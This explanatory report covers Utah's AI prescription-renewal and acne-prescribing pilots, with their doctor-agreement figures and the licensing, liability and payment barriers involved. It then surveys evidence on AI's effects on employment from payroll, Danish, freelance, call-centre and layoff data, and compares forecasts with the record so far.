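An AI system has been renewing prescriptions in Utah since January 2026. The state agreed not to enforce its professional conduct laws against the developer, Doctronic, as long as the company keeps to a contract covering 192 drugs for chronic conditions (*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, 2026). The AI may not start or change a treatment, or renew a controlled drug. The patient confirms their identity online and pays $4, according to Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026). The AI then asks about their health and either recommends a renewal or passes the case to a doctor.

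In the first phase, a doctor approves every renewal. The pilot was still in this phase after seven months, when Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* described the results of the first five. For every 1,000 requests, they correspond to the following:

| | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI recommended renewal (720) | 655 | 65 (the doctor wanted more information) |
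| AI passed the case to a doctor (280) | 193 | 87 (the AI was too cautious) |

A second doctor reviewed the 65 and often agreed with the AI. Both doctors wanted to know more in only about 22 cases. The sample was small, though, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, so the state has started an independent review. The doctors also judged each renewal by the information the AI had gathered. If the AI never asked about a new symptom, the doctor reviewing the renewal may not have known about it.

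The business depends on doctors no longer reviewing most cases. A doctor who earns $150 an hour costs $2.50 a minute, so the $4 fee pays for 96 seconds of the doctor's time. If doctors reviewed only the 280 difficult cases and a tenth of the rest, the same fees would pay for about four and a half minutes per reviewed case.

Under rules that Utah has since tightened, a group of drugs could move to the second phase after 250 filled prescriptions, if officials approved (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*). Even if none of those prescriptions caused serious harm, officials could conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate of serious harm was below about 1.2%. If skipping a three-minute review saved $7.50 and a serious error cost $100,000, skipping it would save money overall only if it added fewer than one such error per 13,000 renewals. Establishing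 that at the same confidence level would take about 40,000 renewals without serious harm.

According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, after about three months the state had received no reports of serious incidents. It also had no robust evidence of benefits, because it had left most measurements of them for later phases.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which learned of the agreement only afterwards, asked the state to suspend the pilot. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the board argues that a renewal is a medical decision because a doctor may need to adjust the dose or check for side effects and new drug interactions. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, adds that laboratory tests may be overdue. The AI passes some cases to a doctor for that reason,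 so the dispute is about how many such cases it misses.

Utah then went further in the autumn, when it allowed an app from Nolla Health to issue initial prescriptions for acne creams. Prices start at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). A doctor approves the prescriptions for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI prescribes on its own and a doctor reviews its decisions daily, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The app can choose only from approved treatments, and it excludes children, pregnant women and people with severe acne.

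### Error, licences and payment

Three different barriers protect doctors' work, and better AI directly lowers only the first of them.

| Task | Harm from a missed error | Does the law require a licensed person? | Who saves if AI is cheaper? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typing up a dictated note | Usually small, since the doctor reads it | No | The hospital |
| Renewing a routine prescription | Usually small, occasionally severe | Yes, outside pilots such as Utah's | The patient or the insurer |
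| Reading a screening mammogram | A cancer found too late | Yes | The screening programme |

Utah began with prescription renewals and acne creams because its officials demand more evidence where a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. They have removed two drugs, butalbital and flecainide, from Doctronic's list.

Licensing can block AI even where errors are rare and do little harm. Utah has relaxed some of its restrictions, but every prescription still goes out under a licensed doctor's name, and the companies must insure themselves or buy malpractice cover. As with the English law firm Garfield, a licence is still required, but most of the human work behind it could disappear. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz imagines each doctor managing thousands more patients, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). If a doctor with 2,000 patients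 could manage 4,000, the country would need half as many doctors for that work, unless people sought more care.

Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI, and legislators in Iowa and Idaho have proposed licences for AI medical services. But a state can't waive federal law. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's app might count as a medical device that needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration. Doctronic's executives wouldn't tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the agency's permission.

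Payment is the barrier people mention least. Suppose a visit costs $150, of which an insured patient pays $20. If a $4 renewal makes the visit unnecessary, the patient saves $16 and the insurer saves $130, but the patient makes the choice. A clinic that replaced the visit with AI would lose the $150 unless insurers agreed to pay for the AI's work. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, lists reimbursement among the unsettled questions.

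A public screening programme that pays for both the radiologists and the software keeps the whole saving, so it has a strong reason to adopt a method like MASAI's. An American radiologist paid by the scan also has a reason to use AI, but will probably use it to read more scans rather than work fewer hours.

### Places with no doctor

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, according to Agweyu and colleagues, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. Where no doctor is available, AI takes no work from doctors, and it only has to be better than no care. The unmet need for legal help is similar, but bad medical advice can do more harm than a lost claim.

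Suppose an illness seriously harms five in 100 untreated patients, two in 100 treated by AI and one in 100 treated by a doctor. AI then prevents three cases of serious harm per 100 people who would otherwise get no care, and adds one per 100 people who would otherwise see a doctor. On these figures, offering AI to everyone prevents more serious harm than it adds as long as fewer than three-quarters of the people who use it would otherwise see a doctor.

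Neither African trial made this comparison, because in both, AI advised a trained health worker and every patient received care. The trials tested whether AI could improve a basic service rather than replace a missing one. Abaluck and colleagues also cite a large trial in Nigeria in which sending one more doctor to a public clinic significantly improved patients' health, a result that no AI trial described here has matched.

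The main objection to using AI in such places is that it could create a two-tier service in which only the rich see doctors and everyone else uses software. Health care already has tiers, as Kenya's clinical officers show, and withholding AI from people who have no doctor doesn't provide them with one. The objection is stronger if AI changes what governments and clinics do. For example, a ministry might decide not to train doctors because an AI consultation costs four cents.

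Similarly, a rural American clinic may depend on income from simple visits to keep a doctor for difficult ones. If an app takes over acne treatment and prescription renewals, the clinic could close, and people with chest pain would have to travel further. Utah's officials list difficulties for rural health systems among the risks people have raised. Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, argues, by contrast, that AI matters most for people who would otherwise go without care. In the same town, an app could reach people who never saw a doctor and also draw away the patients whose fees kept one there.

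## What employment and pay data show so far

American unemployment was 4% in November 2026, four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). These figures show a weak month but not mass displacement. But such totals would miss much of what the cost-threshold argument predicts, such as a translator losing half her work while still counting as employed, or a firm no longer recruiting trainees without laying anyone off.

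### Young workers on American payrolls

The most detailed American evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks a fixed set of firms with a combined 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores and measures how employment in each group has changed since ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

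Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs is now 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with the rest, up from a 15% shortfall in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Base pay has hardly diverged either, though the records leave out bonuses and shares.

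The gap comes from firms hiring fewer young workers into exposed jobs. Those already in these jobs have become less likely to leave or lose them. One would expect this pattern if AI takes over the separate, supervised tasks that firms used to give to juniors.

The link between AI and employment also depends on how people use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of what people do with Claude to separate occupations where AI mostly does the task (automated use) from those where it mostly helps a person (assisting use). In occupations with automated use one standard deviation higher, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less. The difference was about 4 points for those aged 26 to 30 and close to zero for workers over 40. Assisting use had no such link with job losses and was associated with slightly faster employment growth for workers over 40.

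A gap this large can still have little effect on total employment. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups. A 21-point gap among those workers amounts to at most about 1.2% of all jobs in the sample. Employment grew by 6% in the whole sample and by 4% in the most exposed group. This fits Esposito and Zhang's finding that job losses were not clearly larger in exposed industries.

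The 19% figure may not hold for the whole country, because ADP's sample leans towards large firms and some of the missing jobs may have moved to small ones. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment grew 13 points less in the most exposed group than in the least exposed group in ADP's payroll data, but only 2 points less in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. In professional, information and financial services, the gap is similar in both sources, at 23 points in the payroll data and 21 in the survey. The sources differ mainly in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people in exposed jobs doing better than their peers. The payroll result is therefore most believable for workplaces like accounting and law firms.

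### Danish workers and workplaces

ADP's records don't identify the firms, so nobody can use them to check whether firms that use AI are the ones hiring fewer young people. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, could check this in Denmark. They used a late-2024 survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, legal professionals, customer support specialists and software developers. They linked the answers to official monthly records of pay and hours, then compared people and workplaces that had adopted chatbots with similar ones that hadn't, before and after ChatGPT's release.

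The estimated effects on earnings and hours centre on zero, and the data rule out average effects larger than 2%. This holds even for daily chatbot users. Employment of young workers in exposed occupations has fallen in Denmark too, but it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. This is the best evidence against blaming AI for the American gap.

Danish workers did save time. Where employers encouraged chatbots, paid for them and gave training, 19% of workers said they saved more than an hour a day. But 85% of chatbot users said they spent the saved time on other tasks. AI does some of their work, but the employer still pays for the same hours, as with the five office workers who each get a day a week free because nobody can share out the rest of their work.

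Workers spend some of the time AI saves them on new tasks it creates. At workplaces with active chatbot programmes, about 17% of users had taken on these tasks, such as reviewing AI output or writing policies for its use. The new tasks are an example of Acemoglu and Restrepo's reinstatement effect, though reviewing output counts as a cost in the adoption rule.

Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for AI users who changed occupation than for other employed workers, but the group was too small to move the average. AI may not explain all of this difference, because people who take up new tools and change jobs may also be more ambitious than their colleagues.

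The Danish result is a limited guide to 2026 because the records stop in December 2024, before AI agents could complete much office work, and cover employees but not freelancers. The comparison would also not detect any change that affects adopters and non-adopters equally. For example, if a firm without chatbots stops hiring juniors because it expects to need fewer of them soon, AI has reduced hiring, but the difference between adopters and non-adopters gets smaller.

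### Freelance platforms

Freelancers don't keep drawing a salary while a client tries out ChatGPT. In *Who is AI replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu compared types of work on a large freelance platform, using 1.4 million job posts from July 2021 to July 2023, according to The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, clients were posting 21% fewer writing and coding jobs relative to jobs that depend on manual skills. In a 2024 draft, Demirci and colleagues also estimated a 17% fall in image work after image generators appeared. With fewer posts, freelancers faced more competition for each one.

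*"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found a similar decline in text and programming work after ChatGPT's release, using another large dataset. Clients asked for less work, freelancers offered less, and they completed fewer deals. The drop in supply suggests that some freelancers gave up or moved to other kinds of work.

The coding results may be compatible with Qiao and colleagues' finding that web developers accepted more jobs and earned more after ChatGPT, because the number of job posts can fall while established freelancers accept more work. This could happen if clients use ChatGPT for small scripts but still hire developers for whole websites. The number of posts is also a poor measure of hours worked, since a post may be for a slogan or a book.

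Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* explains why freelance platforms should show AI's effects early. Clients on these platforms buy short, separate projects, so they can stop buying one kind of work immediately. Employees have contracts that are slow to change, and their duties also include meetings, emails and dealing with clients. Platform data can therefore help detect that AI has crossed the cost threshold on a task, but they exaggerate how fast salaried jobs will follow.

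### How the findings fit together

| | American payrolls | Danish records | Freelance platform |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workers | Employees, mostly of larger firms | Employees in 11 exposed occupations | Freelancers |
| Comparison | More and less exposed occupations | Adopters and non-adopters of chatbots | Automation-prone and manual-intensive jobs |
| Latest data | June 2026 | December 2024 | July 2023 |
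| Main result | 19% shortfall at ages 22 to 25, no comparable gap for experienced workers | No average effect above 2% on pay or hours | 21% fewer posts for writing and coding |

A single decision could produce all three results. Suppose a company stops buying product descriptions from a freelancer and has a marketing employee write them with ChatGPT. When the department's trainee leaves, the company doesn't hire another. The freelance platform loses a series of job posts, the company employs one fewer young worker, and the marketing employee using AI works the same hours for the same pay.

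The remaining disagreement is about cause. If AI reduced the hiring of young people in Denmark, workplaces that encouraged its use should have cut more than others, and they didn't. There is a hint in the American data that AI did reduce employment. In the states where people use Claude most, employment of the most exposed young workers fell by about 19%, and the fall was smallest where people use it least. This comparison is weaker than the Danish one because states with many Claude users differ from the others in many other ways, but it covers 18 more months, during which the gap widened.

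Other researchers also disagree. *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) cites work by Tucker at the Census Bureau, who found that hiring of early-career workers fell in exposed industries immediately after ChatGPT's release, though some of the decline may have begun earlier. It also cites a study by Johnston and Makridis, who found that exposure was associated with higher employment across whole sectors. Both findings could be true if growing sectors hire experienced workers.

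### Call centres

Customer support should be among the first jobs outside the four professions that AI affects. It requires no licence, many requests arrive as text, and customers usually know whether an answer solved their problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted that it would be "totally gone", according to Human Resources Director's *AI was meant to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't* (2026).

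The decline so far is much smaller. In October 2026 Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* put the world's call centre workforce 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Of 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the last eight were lower than a year earlier, and the most recent fall is the steepest. In middle-income countries, call centre employment used to move with other office work. Since ChatGPT's release it has stalled or declined while other white-collar employment has kept growing, so a general slump is an unlikely cause.

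The Philippines, one of the main places where Western companies send this work, is still adding jobs. Its contact centres and business process firms employed 1.68 million people in 2025, about 60,000 more than the year before, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). The count includes back-office work as well as calls, and it comes from an industry association that presents AI as good for business (Ayeng, *AI remains helpful to contact centers*, 2026).

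Offshoring helps reconcile the two figures. The global decline began in rich countries. Moving a job from Ohio to Manila adds to the Philippine total but leaves the world total unchanged, so offshoring can't by itself explain the global fall. AI may even be helping the Philippines win work. Economist Emma Harrington told Fortune that countries can trade labour more easily when technology lowers the language barrier.

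The Philippine growth dates from 2025, before Revelio's steepest drop, so it may not have lasted. The wider Philippine outsourcing industry has also lowered its 2028 target from 2.5 million workers to 2.14 million at best. The Straits Times interprets the cut partly as a correction of an ambitious goal, because the new target requires growth of about 4% a year, close to the 3.7% achieved in 2025. American proposals to discourage offshoring could also slow hiring in Manila, regardless of AI's effect.

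The decline is surprisingly slow given how little AI costs. *Where will call center workers go?*, a forum post, puts the cost of a human call at $2 to $10 and that of an AI call at pennies. Suppose a human call costs $6, an AI call costs 10 cents, and a person takes over whenever the AI fails. If failures had no other cost, AI would pay for itself by solving about 2% of calls. But if each failure drove away one customer in three, and each customer was worth $30, roughly Klarna's average annual revenue per customer, a failed call would cost an extra $10 on average. AI would then have to solve about 63% of calls to break even.

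The same post attributes the delay to technology that wasn't good enough and customers who prefer people. Both raise the cost of a failed call. For the same reasons, firms should probably start with simple questions, which AI nearly always gets right, and leave the rest to human agents, as Klarna ended up doing.

Many displaced agents lose income, though they don't necessarily become unemployed. Among workers who left call centres in middle-income countries, 10.8% moved into technical support, customer success, software or data jobs, where median pay was 7% to 13% higher. Half went to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for lower pay.

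### Layoffs that firms blame on AI

The consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas records the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers announced 75,321 cuts in November 2026, up 71% from October (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). They blamed AI for 20,992 of these, more than 16 times as many as in October, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). That brought the number of cuts attributed to AI to 142,393 for the year and 214,218 since Challenger began tracking the category in 2023.

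With about 160 million payroll jobs in the United States, this year's AI-attributed cuts come to less than 0.1% of them. They are growing quickly, but total layoffs are not. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) adds that announced cuts for the first 11 months were down 41% on 2025. Challenger's percentages imply roughly the following:

| Announced cuts, January to November | 2025 | 2026 |
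| --- | --- | --- |
| Blamed on AI | 55,000 | 142,000 |
| All other reasons | 1,095,000 | 536,000 |
| Total | 1,150,000 | 678,000 |

This pattern would appear if firms had begun to attribute ordinary layoffs to AI. A chief executive who cuts staff because sales are poor may prefer to tell investors that the company is becoming more efficient. But the same pattern would appear if layoffs caused by AI really were rising while other layoffs fell. The 16-fold jump between October and November favours some scepticism, because AI did not improve that much in a month. A few large companies can produce such a jump by announcing their plans in the same month.

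In Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), Challenger and the data company Lightcast suggest checking whether the employer's plan names the work that AI will change. This is a sensible test, but some announcements that pass it have little to do with office work. Procter & Gamble, for example, intends to cut its product supply staff by 20% to 30% by 2030 through automation, but many of those people make and move goods, and most of the cuts are years away.

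The count also misses lost freelance work, jobs that firms never fill, and layoffs for which an employer doesn't mention AI. Because the payroll gap comes from reduced hiring, even a fully accurate count of layoffs would miss most of it. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* (2026) turns the announced cuts into an estimate of lost wages for each state. The dashboard doesn't account for jobs that AI creates or people who find new work, so it measures a gross loss. Challenger reports that employers' hiring plans for 2026 are 36% higher than a year earlier, but its figure doesn't show how many of those jobs exist because of AI.

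### Other explanations for the gap

Payroll records don't depend on the reasons firms give, so they aren't affected if managers use AI as an excuse. But something other than AI might still explain the changes they show. The estimates below compare employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds in the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI, at firms with records back to 2018. Without any adjustment, employment grew about 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth.

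Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, which began to rise a few months before ChatGPT's release, in March 2022, leaves the gap at 18 points. High rates hit industries such as construction hardest, where AI can do little of the work, and the gap kept widening after rates had peaked. The adjustment is imperfect because it relies on how occupations responded to rate changes before 2020, mostly in businesses that produce goods.

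Over-hiring explains only part of the decline. By mid-2020, the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI had gained about 13 points on the least exposed, compared with 2018 and 2019. They have since lost about 30, enough to reverse the pandemic gain and leave them about 17 points below where they started. If firms were only correcting their earlier hiring, the decline should have stopped in late 2022. The gap also barely changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude computer occupations, so it is not confined to technology, where over-hiring was most notorious.

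The effects of offshoring and remote work are harder to separate from those of AI, because chatbots can often help with jobs that people can do from home. Adjusting for remote work narrows the gap only to about 15 points. The gap also appears in occupations that are hard to do from home or move abroad, such as bank teller and receptionist. However, Lambert and Schindler, who used online profiles and job adverts, found that remote work accounts for much of the link between AI exposure and weaker junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues couldn't reproduce that result with payroll data.

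Adjusting for education changes the estimate most. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates halves the gap to about 9 points, and in a sample of firms followed only since 2021 it shrinks to 6, which could be due to chance. Graduates who studied during the pandemic may have learned less, or demand for graduates may have fallen for reasons unrelated to AI. But language models are good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks. If AI is replacing that knowledge, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. The true figure could lie between the estimates with and without the adjustment, or outside that range if the estimates have other flaws.

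A general slowdown in hiring could also hurt young people more than others, since they still have to be hired, but that would not explain why they fare worse in exposed occupations that don't require a degree. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson and colleagues caution that their estimates still point the same way after allowing for each firm's overall hiring, but now depend more on the details of the calculation.

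AI has probably reduced the hiring of young people in American jobs exposed to it, because none of the other explanations accounts for why the losses are concentrated in jobs where people use AI to automate tasks. The share of the 19% that is due to AI is unknown.

### Forecasts against the record so far

In May 2025 Dario Amodei said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Humlum and Vestergaard cite a much more modest forecast from Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade.

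Unemployment data so far count against the fast version of Amodei's forecast, in which the rate would have reached 10% within a year. The rate was 4% in November 2026. A steady rise from 4.2% in May 2025 to 10% five years later would have put it at about 5.9% by then. The five-year version is still possible if the rise comes late, which could happen if AI takes over a whole chain of tasks once it masters the hardest one.

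His forecast about entry-level jobs looks less far off. The payroll shortfall for young workers grew by 4 percentage points in the 11 months to June 2026. At that pace it would reach about 36% by May 2030, a severe loss but still short of half. The comparison is rough, because the shortfall measures exposed jobs against less exposed ones and includes losses that AI didn't cause. A straight-line projection may also be too low, because the best score on the Remote Labor Index has risen from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year.

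Acemoglu's forecast fits the steady totals and implies little change in pay or output by now. It is less reassuring about jobs than it seems, though, because he worries most about "so-so" automation, the kind that hardly raises productivity. Slow productivity growth could easily coincide with a shortage of openings for 23-year-olds.
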